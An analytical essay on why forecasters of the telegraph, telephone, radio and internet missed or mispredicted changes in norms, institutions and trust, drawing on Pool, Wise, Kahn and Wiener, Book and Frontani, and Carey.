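# Why forecasters of communication technologies missed changes in norms and institutions, and what that implies for AI

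## What counts as missing an effect

Forecasting the social effects of a communication technology means predicting how people will use it and how their society will change as a result. Engineers, company presidents, reporters and scholars have left a large written record of such forecasts for the telegraph, the telephone, radio, videotex (a service of the 1970s and 1980s that sent pages of text to screens in the home) and the internet. The usual verdict is that they foresaw the devices but missed the changes in manners, trust and government that followed. People are now making similar forecasts about artificial intelligence, and if the verdict is right, it is a reason to doubt those too.

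Whether forecasters missed changes in norms and institutions depends partly on what "missed" means. A forecaster who never thought of an effect made a different mistake from one who expected it thirty years too soon. The telephone is a good test case because its effects have had time to show, and the American political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool used it to develop a method for studying old predictions.

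### Norms, institutions and trust

A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave. In the 1880s, Americans had no norm for answering a telephone, and telephone companies taught them one through advertisements, instruction booklets and corrections from operators. By the 1920s, according to *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a paper on American telephone talk between 1880 and 1920, most people answered promptly and then followed a script. Norms are easiest to see when they conflict. In *Beginnings in the Telephone*, a woman talking loudly into her phone on a train catches another passenger's eye and protests that this is a private conversation. Her call was private under the norms of the telephone but not under those of a railway carriage.

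An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and organisations that people rely on, such as a court, the press or an election. One institution built around the telephone was the regulated monopoly. From 1934 the US government let the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) dominate the country's telephone service, supervised by a federal commission, while state and local commissions regulated service in their own areas. This arrangement lasted until an antitrust suit broke the company up in 1984, as Janna Quitney Anderson recounts in a book excerpt published by Elon University.

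Trust is the willingness to rely on what someone tells you without checking it yourself. In *The hidden messages in computer networks*, Kiesler (1986) describes how early telephone swindlers used the anonymity of the line to trick people into fake business deals, and how people began to worry about whether to believe callers they didn't know. Trust is part of a society's epistemics, or how its members find out what is true and decide whom to believe.

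### Forecasts of products, channels and effects

A product forecast predicts that a device or service will exist by a certain date or in a certain number of homes. In 1953 Mark Sullivan, president of the Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company, predicted a telephone that people would carry about like a watch, a story Truth or Fiction verified in *'No Escape From Telephones'*. Much professional technology forecasting is of this kind. The definition in the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* covers the invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion of a machine, material or technique. A forecaster could predict these things well for a whole career without considering manners or courts.

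A channel forecast is a prediction about which medium people will use for an activity. At a demonstration in London in 1879, a bystander said the telephone would make the telegraph as obsolete as the Birmingham stage-coach. The reporter, writing in The Spectator's *The Telephone Exchange*, doubted the change would go that far but expected short telephone calls to replace business letters.

An effect forecast predicts how use of the technology will change society, including its norms and institutions. The same article quotes one by Arnold White, who wrote to the *Times* that a busy man would be able to stay away from town without neglecting his affairs.

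Forecasters seldom separated predictions about products from predictions about institutions. Herbert Casson, who published a history of the telephone in about 1910, ended it with a chapter on *The Future of the Telephone*. He made a product forecast, that a national system would let any two people in the country talk. He then made an institutional one, that the system would not be competitive, since no farmer would run his farm on competitive lines. Anyone who grades Casson has to assess the two forecasts separately.

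### First-level and second-level effects

The best-known attempt to separate obvious effects from others is in *Connections* (1991), Lee Sproull and Sara Kiesler's book on email in organisations. They drew on a decade of research in workplaces that already had email, and began with the social history of the railroad, the typewriter and the telephone. First-level effects make existing activities more efficient, for example by lowering the bill for interoffice mail. Second-level effects are changes in who deals with whom, whose views are heard and what people expect of each other.

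Boyd (2015), in *Sproull and Kiesler on The Impact of Email on Business*, quotes the four claims that go with the distinction. Inventors and early adopters stress planned uses and give too little weight to second-level effects. Unanticipated consequences usually have less to do with efficiency than with how people interact and organise themselves. These consequences emerge slowly, as people renegotiate their habits. Both the technology and the society that takes it up shape them.

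Five years earlier, Kiesler had applied a three-part version to the telephone. The intended effect was better business communication. A century before she wrote, all but six of the 300 listings in the Pittsburgh directory were business numbers. The transient effects included party lines without privacy and telephone swindlers. The permanent effects were social. People kept up friendships across distances, women gained independence, and teenagers went on talking to each other after school. Classing distrust of strange callers as transient looks hasty, given how many swindlers still call. The example also shows that an assessment of how the telephone affected trust may depend on the year in which it is made.

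Kiesler defined the permanent social effects as the *unintended* ones. If this definition assumes that planners didn't foresee these effects, then finding that they missed them tells us nothing new. Unintended effects can also be foreseen. No telephone company set out to help criminals, but Anderson, drawing on Pool's collection, lists help for criminals among the things that people in the late nineteenth century expected from the telephone. So "second-level" is only useful for a test if it describes the content of a change and leaves open whether anyone foresaw it.

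Other writers have not always used it that way. Rennecker and Godwin (2008), in *Theorizing the Unintended Consequences of Instant Messaging for Worker Productivity*, borrowed the idea to argue that instant messaging would bring more interruptions, more simultaneous conversations and more messages to handle, eroding the productivity gains that sellers promised. They called these consequences "second-order", but lost productivity is the same kind of effect as the promised gains, so by content it is first-level.

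### Pool's four types

In his retrospective technology assessment of the telephone, published in 1983, Pool collected 186 predictions made over 65 years and compared them with what happened. He sorted them into four types according to what the forecaster had asserted. Book and Frontani later used the same types in *Forecasting the Internet* for 244 predictions published in the press between 1993 and 1995. The telephone examples below illustrate the form of each type, but their classification is not Pool's.

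| Type | Form of the prediction | Telephone example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | People will use the telephone in manner x | They will call the fire brigade with it (The Spectator) |
| B | People will use it in manner x, and society will change in manner y | Businessmen will run their affairs by telephone, and so can stay away from town (White, in The Spectator) |
| C | With wide use of the telephone, society will change in manner x | It will further democracy (a common expectation, listed by Elon University) |
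| D | Other propositions | Britain needs telephones less than America does, because it has plenty of errand boys (William Preece of the British Post Office, 1878, quoted by Elon University) |

Type B is the most useful to a grader. A type B forecaster predicts both a use and a consequence of that use, so if the consequence fails to appear, the grader can check whether people ever took up the use. A type C forecaster predicts a consequence without specifying the use. However, the scheme does not line up neatly with products, channels and effects. A prediction of how many homes will have a telephone describes neither a manner of use nor a change in society, so by the wording it belongs in D, the category for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere.

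People can sort predictions consistently without being able to judge whether they came true. Book and Frontani had their coders check each other at every stage and got agreement of 89 to 100 percent. But the researchers declined to mark the predictions right or wrong, because most forecasters had worded theirs too vaguely to measure. A vague prediction isn't evidence of a miss or a success, so a count that treats it as either will mislead.

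### Four ways to miss

The clearest kind of miss is an effect that occurred but that the forecaster never mentioned. Telephone promoters assumed that people would use the telephone much as they used the telegraph, for short, purposeful messages. Fischer (1990), in a study of American telephone advertising, found that customers turned it into a way to socialize, despite the industry's resistance. According to Smithsonian Magazine, one company manager counted the calls on his lines in 1909 and classed 30 percent of them as "idle gossip", at an average of seven and a half minutes each. Companies realized only later that they could sell the telephone as a way to socialize.

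A claim that an effect was missed has to specify who missed it. The telephone industry missed sociability, but Anderson lists public expectations from the late nineteenth century that the telephone would bring people closer together and relieve loneliness. It would therefore be wrong to write that "forecasters" in general missed it. Omission is also the hardest kind of miss to establish, because it requires a search of the record, and the record favours people who got into print.

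Sometimes a forecaster identifies what a technology will change but gets the direction wrong. Kiesler writes that many managers imagined the telephone as a way to broadcast orders to employees when they were out of the building, and so tighten their control. Employees used it to talk back. She offers this as history and doesn't measure it, but it is clear enough that the managers expected the telephone to change authority at work and were wrong about the direction.

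A predicted effect can also arrive in another place or from another cause. In 1898 Arthur Mee described in *The Strand* a "Pleasure Telephone" that would bring news, music and sermons into the home. Broadcasting did reach the home, but only with radio, as the Victorian Voices index of the magazine's articles points out.

Last, a forecaster can be right about the kind of change and wrong about its size or date. S. C. Gilfillan wrote in 1912 that millions of people would watch the same performance at home, and named 1930 as the year. Most Americans got their home theatre in the 1950s.

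### Carty's world telephone

One forecast can fail in all of these ways at once. In February 1920 John J. Carty addressed the National Research Council, a body of American scientists, in Washington. Carty rose from chief engineer to vice president of AT&T, and a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits him with creating the largest industrial research organisation in the world. Few people were better placed to know what telephones could do. According to the Washington Herald's *Wireless Talk Over World Will Bring Universal Peace, Telephone Expert Predicts* (1920), he said that within "a comparatively few years" a wireless system would let people on different continents talk as easily as neighbours in one town. He predicted that it would break down suspicion between nations, end war, and lead nations to a common tongue, or at least a common understanding of languages.

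The date is the easiest part of Carty's prediction to check. According to *A Web Around the World, Part 6* (2022), a worldwide telecommunications network arrived by about the middle of the century, after decades of small steps. That is some thirty years, more than most people would call comparatively few, but Carty gave no number. In another version, which Anderson quotes, he wrote only that the system would come "someday", a prediction that can't be shown to be late.

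War did not end, but it is safer to count Carty's forecast as wrong about the size of the effect than about its direction. He expected an enormous effect, and if there was one, it was too small to see. To call the direction wrong, one would have to show that easier calling made nations *more* suspicious of each other, and the wars after 1920 don't show that. The case for a wrong direction is stronger for individual callers. Carty thought easy conversation would dissolve suspicion, but swindlers had already given telephone users a new reason to be suspicious.

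Carty's forecast of a common tongue was partly right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. English is now the usual second language of trade, science and air travel, mainly because of British rule and American wealth. The telephone seems to have played a supporting part at most.

In the Herald's report, Carty says nothing about who would own a world telephone system, who would set its prices or which country's law would apply to a call. This omission is odd coming from him, since the US government had taken control of the country's telephone lines during the First World War, and its regulators would settle the same questions for AT&T in 1934. He also doesn't say when it is decent to call someone on another continent. But the newspaper printed only a summary, so he may have said more.

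### A remedy for each miss

Carty had already thought a good deal about society. Someone who knew only that he "missed the social effects" might advise him to think harder about it, but that would not have corrected his error.

The remedy for an error like his date is to ask resolvable questions, which have a date and a rule for judging later whether the forecast was right. A forecaster who answers many of them can learn how far off he tends to be. Precision would not have helped with ownership and regulation, because no one asked about them. Avoiding such omissions takes more people and a longer list of questions, including what the regulator will do and what the operators and the people on the receiving end expect. Where the cause is wrong, the forecaster needs to write down the steps from use to consequence, in effect turning a type C prediction into a type B, and then ask what else could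 bring about the same result.

Errors about the direction of an effect are the most likely to survive careful argument, because there is often a plausible explanation for the wrong direction. A small trial can catch errors that reasoning can't. Kiesler and her colleagues had managers make investment decisions in groups of three, with half of the decisions made face to face and half through a computer program. One choice was between a certain gain of $20,000 and an even chance of $40,000 or nothing; another was between a certain loss and a gamble. When the groups met in person, they behaved as individuals usually do, playing safe with gains and gambling to avoid losses. On the computer, the same groups leaned slightly towards risk in both cases and were just as confident in their decisions. Results from three people making an imaginary investment may not hold for a company, let alone a country.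 But the result surprised the experimenters, and they had it while many executives were only beginning to install the technology.

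## Archived predictions, counted and graded

A small trial can correct a single forecast. To find out whether forecasters in general miss social effects, researchers need to gather many old predictions, including the dull ones, and check them against what happened. Several have gathered such predictions, and some have also checked them.

### Effects and technical changes

Writers often claim, usually without numbers, that forecasts of technologies' social effects are worse than forecasts of the technologies themselves. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, an online guide, for example, rates the record on specific technologies as poor and the record on their implications as "even worse".

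Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects with the outcomes. There were 1,556 predictions, according to Armstrong (1980) in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions of effects did significantly worse than predictions of technical changes.

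This is the strongest support any count gives the usual verdict, but it is weaker than it sounds. "Significantly" here means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, and in a sample this large even a modest gap can be statistically significant. If the predictions had split evenly between the two kinds, a difference of about five percentage points would have been enough. An overall success rate below half also casts doubt on the idea that forecasters of the time could at least foresee the machines.

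Wise found that accuracy was weakly related, at best, to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Armstrong, describing the same study, reports that people with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders. The accounts differ somewhat, but experts had little advantage in either, so John Carty's credentials were a poor reason to believe his prediction about world peace.

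### Why communication devices were easier to foresee

Wise covered all kinds of technology, and communication technology turns out to be unusual. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the century ended. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge the forecasts. Each expert rated every item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

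The judges found about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but less than about half in every other field. One of the best-rated forecasts, made in 1967, was cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", which is a fair description of broadband. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

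Other graders have found the same pattern. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports a mean accuracy of 0.87 for 38 forecasts about sensing, command and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for 43 forecasts about weapons, protection and platforms such as vehicles. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

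The first half of the usual verdict, that forecasters foresaw the inventions, holds up well for communication technology, at least from the 1960s on. But Albright's judges graded a list of technical innovations, not predictions of what cheap computers would do to courts or newspapers, so their 80 percent can't be compared with a lower score for effects. Of the nine fields, "Lifestyle" was the closest to social life, and the judges found half or fewer of its forecasts correct, according to the Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*

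Albright's explanation also suggests why skill at forecasting devices might not carry over to forecasting social norms. An engineer in 1967 could plot the cost of sending a message, but nobody had a curve for how private people would expect their messages to be. Mullins, of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, later checked at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, including some on economics and demographics. Graders can check forecasts in those fields against official statistics, but few such statistics exist for social norms.

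### How often people wrote about effects

Forecasters of communication technology often wrote about society. In the telephone predictions that Pool collected, as Book and Frontani summarise them, the main subjects were whether people would be able to get the telephone, what they might use it for, the side effects of that use, how it would interact with other technologies, and whether it would help to meet social goals. Most of the predictions touched on the economics of telephone service, but few of the forecasters had analysed the market. Pool thought that the best predictions came from people who considered the market and the technology together. Knowing the engineering was not enough to predict who would be able to afford a call.

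Book and Frontani took their internet predictions mainly from *The New York Times*, *Wired*, other newspapers and magazines, and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When they sorted these by subject, the largest group was general statements about what the internet would do to society. When they sorted them by Pool's four types, they found no significant differences between the telephone and the internet, though a somewhat larger share of the internet predictions concerned manners of use. They showed the shares in a bar chart without percentages, so their finding is only roughly that people writing about a new medium divided their attention between uses and consequences in much the same way in both periods.

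Elon University and the Pew Internet & American Life Project later built a much bigger collection, with more than 4,000 predictions from 1990 to 1995. Each record in the database gives the predictor, the context, the date, the topic and subtopic, the publication, whether the words are a direct quotation, and the name of the person who logged it, but not what happened. Under "Community/Culture", the database includes a 1992 passage in which the writer Tom Forester argued that home life had stayed basically the same despite microwaves, video recorders and home faxes. This remark about the past may imply a prediction, but someone had to decide that it did, and a different student might have left it out.

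Book and Frontani found only one prediction about online chat, which they were calling a phenomenon by 2002. It appeared in *The New York Times* and said that chatting could never substitute for meeting in person, partly because people talk faster than they type. They also found little on privacy, and suggest that people thought of posting online as something like making a speech from a park bench. But one of the few privacy predictions they found was excellent. Stewart Baker said that the biggest threats to privacy would come from "what we reveal willingly", a forecast about a norm that he made about a decade before social networks gave people a place to reveal so much. A subject that one person discusses well has not been missed in the same way as one that nobody raises, but a count of mentions barely distinguishes them.

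### The visionaries of the 1990s

Forecasters from 1993 to 1995 contradicted each other on the larger questions about institutions, and together their predictions covered most of the possibilities. All the predictions below come from Book and Frontani's collection.

| Question | One prediction | A contrary prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will anyone police the internet? | There will be no "bit police" (Negroponte) | Foreign governments will look for ways to control it, and won't apologise (Baker) |
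| What will happen to middlemen? | Musicians' work will go straight to the listener's stereo (Adam Curry of MTV) | Much of the money will go to trusted intermediaries (Esther Dyson, an industry analyst) |
| What will happen to small businesses? | Firms in Montana will trade with Estonia (an unnamed forecaster) | Online shopping will "finish what Wal-Mart started" (Richard Sclove, a policy specialist) |
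| Will it change politics? | Ordinary people will take a much larger part in democracy (a St. Louis newspaper reporter) | No computer network will change the way government works (a *Newsweek* essayist) |

One can accurately quote Baker and Dyson to show that people in the 1990s foresaw the internet, or Negroponte and Curry to show that they did not. A legislator in 1995 had difficulty knowing whom to believe, and the large number of predictions did not help.

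John Perry Barlow, who helped to found the online freedom group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was among the most quoted of these forecasters and among the most wrong about institutions. He predicted that nobody could patch or expand intellectual property law to contain digital expression, and that censorship of the internet was technically impossible. His reasoning about the technology was sound, since copying did become almost free, but he did not allow for how legislatures and police forces would respond. The US Congress patched copyright law in 1998, and several governments now censor the internet very effectively.

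The political communication scholar David Karpf, who has read the whole back catalogue of *Wired* and then started again for a book, thinks this mistake is typical. In a conversation with Jackson and Miller published by the Social Science Research Council, he says popular predictions go wrong because they leave out how people who already hold power will respond and how the need to make money will change the technology. He blames the genre, whose writers make heroes of inventors and are often selling something. He recalls that when critics pointed out in the 1990s that many people had no access to the internet, futurists replied that this would sort itself out over time.

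Karpf's reading is one scholar's judgement, not a count, and Book and Frontani's collection contains counterexamples. Baker thought about governments and Dyson about who would get paid. Mitch Kapor, who founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation with Barlow, told *Wired* readers that in the worst case large corporations would run the networks as "electronic narcotics". So *Wired* did print the worry about money. Karpf's claim works better as one about which predictions got the most space. A fair test would weight each prediction by how many people read it, which none of these studies has done.

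Whether a prediction can be graded depends mostly on its subject. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, more than double the true number. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted 300 million by the end of the decade and was close. Dave Chalk, an industry expert who meant to be cautious, predicted that 5 percent of retail purchases would happen online by then. The American share was still under 1 percent in 2000 and took roughly another twelve years to reach 5 percent. All three predictions were about adoption. The engineer Bob Smith instead predicted that violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent feature of the culture by 2015. His prediction had a date but no clear test for whether it was wrong.

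People forecast social effects often in Pool's and Book's collections, and badly in Wise's. These findings can both be true, and vagueness may partly explain why they seem to conflict. A grader can drop a vague forecast of an effect, which leaves a sample of unusually concrete ones, or keep it and decide what its author meant. Either choice could change the score for effects by more than the roughly five points needed for a significant result.

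### The grader's share of the grade

Published scores vary widely. Kott and Perconti, whose two groups average about 0.75, compare their results with a figure of 0.14 from Fye and colleagues. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put his own success rate at 86 percent, while Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a series of well-known futurists, gave him 7 percent. The two may not have graded the same predictions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, most of which must come from what each grader counted as correct.

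The Wilson Quarterly reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, graded the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) and found about 80 percent at least partly right, far above Wise's figure for Americans of the same period. Wells may really have been that good, and some of his hits were about society, such as the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington. But "at least partly right" is a generous standard. People also still read Wells partly because he was right so often, and hardly anyone has graded his forgotten rivals.

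Graders also rarely know how sure the forecaster was. Muehlhauser tried to work this out for Kahn and Wiener, who wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. They gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, at even odds "give or take a factor of five", which allows a probability of up to 83 percent. Items on the main list should therefore have been likelier than that, but about 45 percent came true. On this reading, they were hugely overconfident. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, and Muehlhauser had to argue that the list was an exception. He also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same items, so it is hard to tell which correct predictions were impressive. Pervasive business use of computers, for example, may have been easy to predict.

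For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he later looked for large, systematic evaluations of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found only a few, including Albright's and Kott and Perconti's, and concluded that all of them had serious limitations. He considered grading some old forecasts himself but decided the results wouldn't be worth the effort.

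Book and Frontani declined to grade the predictions but did so anyway. They conclude that successful predictions "far outweigh" what was absent, and they list as successes online booksellers, airline tickets, special-interest groups with more power and a society that is "more global". They also declare the sceptical journalists wrong, including the *Newsweek* essayist who had written that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher and no network would change how government works. At least the first two of these claims still held in 2002, when daily newspapers were still being delivered and the CD-ROM had not replaced the teacher. Book and Frontani seem to have judged the essay by its tone, which had aged badly, rather than by its separate claims.

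Their list of omissions also looks dated. They thought it significant that forecasters had not foreseen the power of internet service providers such as AOL, which most Americans went through to reach the web in 2002. Within a few years most people were going online without passing through AOL's pages, so the omission now looks harmless. They also write that the archive has only one reference to spam, although an earlier chapter quotes one forecaster on the exponential growth of "UseNet abuse" and another who thought widespread spamming would destroy the network. If people who built an archive of 244 items can lose track of what is in it, a claim that "nobody foresaw" something across a decade of print deserves considerable suspicion.

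### Who got into print

Book and Frontani cite research in which high school seniors did as well as industry experts and academics at predicting which technologies would succeed, but they note that no one publishes the seniors' forecasts. Most of the people in their archive had a stake in the internet, and Book and Frontani concede that critics might call *Wired* the voice of a "digital elite". Anderson writes, in an excerpt from a book on the Elon collection included in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, that people who try to foresee a technology's consequences often hope to make a profit. Such an archive over-represents people who want the technology to succeed, and they have little reason to dwell on how it might affect trust.

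The search method narrows the sample further. Book and Frontani searched a newspaper database for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast", adding "information superhighway" and a few other terms because "Internet" was not yet in general use. This finds people who say they are predicting, but changes in norms tend to surface first as complaints about rudeness, requests for advice or arguments over the rules of a discussion group, and people writing these seldom use the word "forecast". Sarah Jackson, in the conversation with Karpf and colleagues, gives a later example. Feminists, and especially women of colour, were describing the trolling and fake accounts they faced on Twitter at least five years before the subject became a general worry. In hindsight, their posts were among the best forecasts anyone made, but a search for "predict" would have missed them.

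The archives also stop early. Pool found that visionary writing about the telephone dried up once a significant number of American homes had one, a stage he called technology maturity. Following him, Book and Frontani treated the internet as mature by 1995 and ended their collection that year, before most Americans were online and well before social networks. If Sproull and Kiesler are right that second-level effects emerge slowly, these collections end just as the evidence begins to appear. They leave out anyone who changed their forecast after watching people use the internet for the next ten years, except for the experts whom Elon and Pew began to survey in 2004.

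## What was expected of the telegraph, telephone and radio

Historians of the telegraph, the telephone and radio can follow a forecast for decades, well past the point where the archives of predictions end. They can't provide the counts that those archives allow, because each historian selects the predictions that interest him, but they can trace how a norm or institution developed and then ask who had expected it.

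### The telegraph

In 1838, Samuel Morse predicted that the telegraph would make "one neighborhood of the whole country". The preacher Gardner Spring expected a "spiritual harvest" because thought now travelled by steam and magnetic wires. Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote in an 1858 book that "it is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist" once all the nations of the earth could exchange thoughts. James Carey's *Communication as Culture* (1989) collects these passages and calls their style "the rhetoric of the electrical sublime".

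The American Civil War began three years after Briggs and Maverick's book. The first Atlantic cable, which had inspired much of this talk, worked only briefly. The historian Menahem Blondheim, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires*, says the famous exchange of greetings over the cable between Queen Victoria and President Buchanan is largely a myth. The myth helped Cyrus Field, the financier behind the cable, keep a monopoly on the right to land cables along the Canadian and north-eastern American coasts.

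In 1857 Sir William Andrews, who was promoting a railway through the Euphrates valley, quoted an anonymous writer who set aside the "moral effects" of a telegraph between Europe and India and expected the line to make money and "strengthen British rule". Carey thinks this forecast was closer to the truth than loftier ones. He explains that while orders travelled by ship, it was hard to tell whether London or its governors abroad were making colonial policy. With a cable, London could give instructions and investors could keep control of money they had put into distant countries, so power moved from the colonies to the capital.

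Carey makes some careless errors, such as writing that the word "empire" entered the language in about 1870, when it was already centuries old. But his account of how cables shifted control doesn't depend on that. By that account, Briggs and Maverick, who expected a free exchange among equals, were wrong about the size of the effect and, for people governed from London, also about its direction.

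They also said nothing, at least in what Carey quotes, about news agencies, commodity exchanges or clocks, where he finds the telegraph's largest effects. A news agency sold the same report to newspapers of opposing parties, so it had to leave out party politics. Telegraph companies charged by the word, which discouraged anecdote and analysis, and reports could not rely on local slang or irony if readers in Maine and California were to understand them in the same way. Correspondents who had explained events in long letters gave way to local contributors who wired the bare facts for someone else to write up. On this account, the norm that reporters keep their opinions out of the news began partly as a way to sell the same story to every newspaper.

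Carey calls part of this explanation an "old saw" that he has repeated himself, and he doesn't test it, for example by comparing newspapers that used a news agency with newspapers that did not. It is also unclear whether forecasters missed the change. Carey mentions in passing that enthusiasts envisioned a new form of reporting and a more scientific kind of knowledge, while Henry David Thoreau thought the telegraph would make communication trivial. Together, these predictions describe the wire report fairly well, but not the news agency that sold it.

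Forecasters do seem to have missed how the telegraph would change markets. Before it arrived, a merchant who learned that wheat was more expensive in St Louis than in Cincinnati could buy in one city and sell in the other, a practice called arbitrage. Once every dealer knew both prices, the difference shrank to roughly the cost of transport. Next month's price was still uncertain, so traders turned to futures, contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. Exchanges sorted grain into standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it, and traders who didn't want the wheat itself could trade warehouse receipts for it without moving it. Chicago's exchange opened in 1848, the year the telegraph reached the city. Some people had expected the telegraph to end war, but Carey cites nobody who expected it to produce this kind of market.

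It is harder to say how much of this the telegraph caused. In the 1820s price changes in the eastern states took two years to affect Cincinnati, but by 1840 they took four months, and by 1857 the effect was immediate. The fall from two years to four months came before the first commercial telegraph, and was due mainly to canals and turnpikes. Traders were also using contracts for goods in transit before the telegraph arrived. The telegraph finished a change that was already well advanced, and someone watching prices in 1840 might have seen where it was heading.

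Standard time was forecast in a sense, because someone campaigned for it. Until 1883 most American towns set their clocks by the sun or by a larger town nearby. When it was noon in Washington, it was 12:12 in New York and 12:24 in Boston, and Wisconsin had thirty-nine local times. Trains running on different clocks collided, and in 1870 a New Yorker, Charles Dowd, proposed time zones an hour apart. Congress would not adopt them, but the railroads eventually did, using a version that William Allen, a civil engineer, had adjusted to suit trade. On 18 November 1883 an observatory in Pennsylvania signalled Chicago by telegraph, and the city stopped its clocks for nine minutes and thirty-two seconds to switch to the new time.

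People held protest meetings against standard time, some of them religious, and called it "Vanderbilt's time" after the railroad family. But towns began switching within months, although standard time did not become law until the First World War. Carey credits the telegraph, which could send the time faster than any train could carry it. But the railroads had the reason to want a common time and the power to impose one. Even a careful forecaster in 1845 would probably not have predicted time zones by thinking only about the telegraph.

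### Western Union and the telephone

The best-known blunder in the history of the telephone is Western Union's refusal to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patents. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight*, the telegraph company's president, William Orton, turned them down at $100,000 in late 1876 and called the telephone an "electrical toy". Many retellings add an internal memo that calls Bell's plan "idiotic on the face of it", but Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which builds on research by the writer Phil Lapsley, found that the memo is a fabrication. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, and its supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railroad lawyer who never ran Western Union. The $100,000 price comes from a single recollection by Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, in 1915.

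Orton does seem to have refused an offer, and he had business reasons. Western Union relied on short commercial messages and could send four at once down one wire, whereas a telephone of 1876 carried one weak voice a short distance. He also hated the seller, Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer and future father-in-law, who had lobbied Congress to set up a rival telegraph under the Post Office. Depew recalled in his memoirs that Orton had told him the device was only a toy, and that if it had any value, Western Union already owned a better patent. According to the Telecommunications History Group's *The Telephone Patent Follies*, Western Union changed its mind within a year, bought rival inventions and went into the telephone business, and Bell's company sued it in 1878. Orton was about a year late and backed the wrong patents, mistakes that had nothing to do with norms.

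Hubbard is the more useful forecaster to study. *WU v. Bell* (2010), a summary of an article by the historian Bernard Carlson, describes him as a critic of private monopoly who wanted telegraph service to be cheap enough for social as well as business messages. He was right that people would want to use the wires socially but wrong about the institution, because the company that grew out of Bell's patents became the next great private monopoly.

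### The telephone as a broadcaster

Many early forecasters pictured the telephone as a way to send one performance to many listeners. Bell demonstrated it in 1876 with Hamlet's soliloquy, and the audience for the first transmission from Boston to New York heard "Yankee Doodle" played on an organ. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among the entertainments of every city on earth. In 1891 the London theatre manager Sir Augustus Harris had a hundred microphones installed in two theatres for his private use, with an extension to his stables, according to a chronology in Mercurians (2008).

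Budapest had a commercial telephone news service from 1893. Thomas Denison, an American who visited in May 1900, expected a fad and found a company with 6,200 subscribers, nine reporters and about 180 employees. *The Telephone Newspaper* (Denison, 1901) describes a daily programme that ran from 10.30 in the morning to 10.30 at night. Readers with strong voices took ten-minute turns giving stock prices at fixed times, reports from parliament, and summaries at 1.30 and 6 for people who had missed the news. The service also offered concerts in the late afternoon and a children's concert every Thursday. It carried no editorials, and advertisers paid one florin for twelve seconds between items.

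A subscription to Budapest's "telephone newspaper" cost 18 florins a year, against 150 for an ordinary telephone. In a city of nearly 600,000, subscriptions brought in about 111,600 florins, roughly enough to cover running costs of 108,000 to 120,000, and advertising could cover any shortfall. Denison thought Americans would "probably soon" have an improved version, but they didn't copy it on any scale. Subscriptions in Budapest peaked at 7,629 in 1899, according to TheArticle's *How the world's only "telephone newspaper" took off*, and the upheavals after the First World War destroyed most of the wires. In 1925 the service lent its studio to the new radio station, and the two later broadcast the same programmes.

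Broadcasting by telephone failed everywhere except Budapest, but the idea was a very good forecast of how people would spend an evening. By 1900 the Budapest service had a timetable, a children's programme and advertisements that listeners could not skip. Anyone wondering in 1920 how radio might be funded could have found a working example described in a magazine nearly twenty years old.

### Crime and conversation

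Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime. The companies that built the system and experts in law enforcement did not. Others, as Anderson noted, expected it to help criminals. Police and swindlers both used it, as the two groups expected, but the prediction that it would defeat crime clearly overstated its effect. Nobody can now work out whether the telephone slightly reduced crime by letting people call the police or slightly increased it through fraud, because cities, police forces and the law were changing at the same time.

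Fischer documented the telephone industry's neglect of sociable calls. This was a different sort of error, because the companies could see their customers making such calls. Advertisements recommended the telephone for news, grocery orders and urgent messages, and Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series on the history of invention, describes companies complaining about frivolous use and telling customers to be businesslike. The Bell company did not start telling long-distance customers "Your voice is you!" until the 1920s.

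Competition from cars seems to have changed the companies' minds. A review of Fischer's *America Calling* in the *Journal of Industrial Teacher Education* reports that when the companies realised Americans were buying more cars than telephones, they changed their marketing to match what customers actually did. Until then, they had seen evidence of sociable calling for roughly forty years and treated it as misuse. They had turned their forecast of how people would use the telephone into a rule about how people ought to use it, so they were slow to revise the forecast when customers behaved differently.

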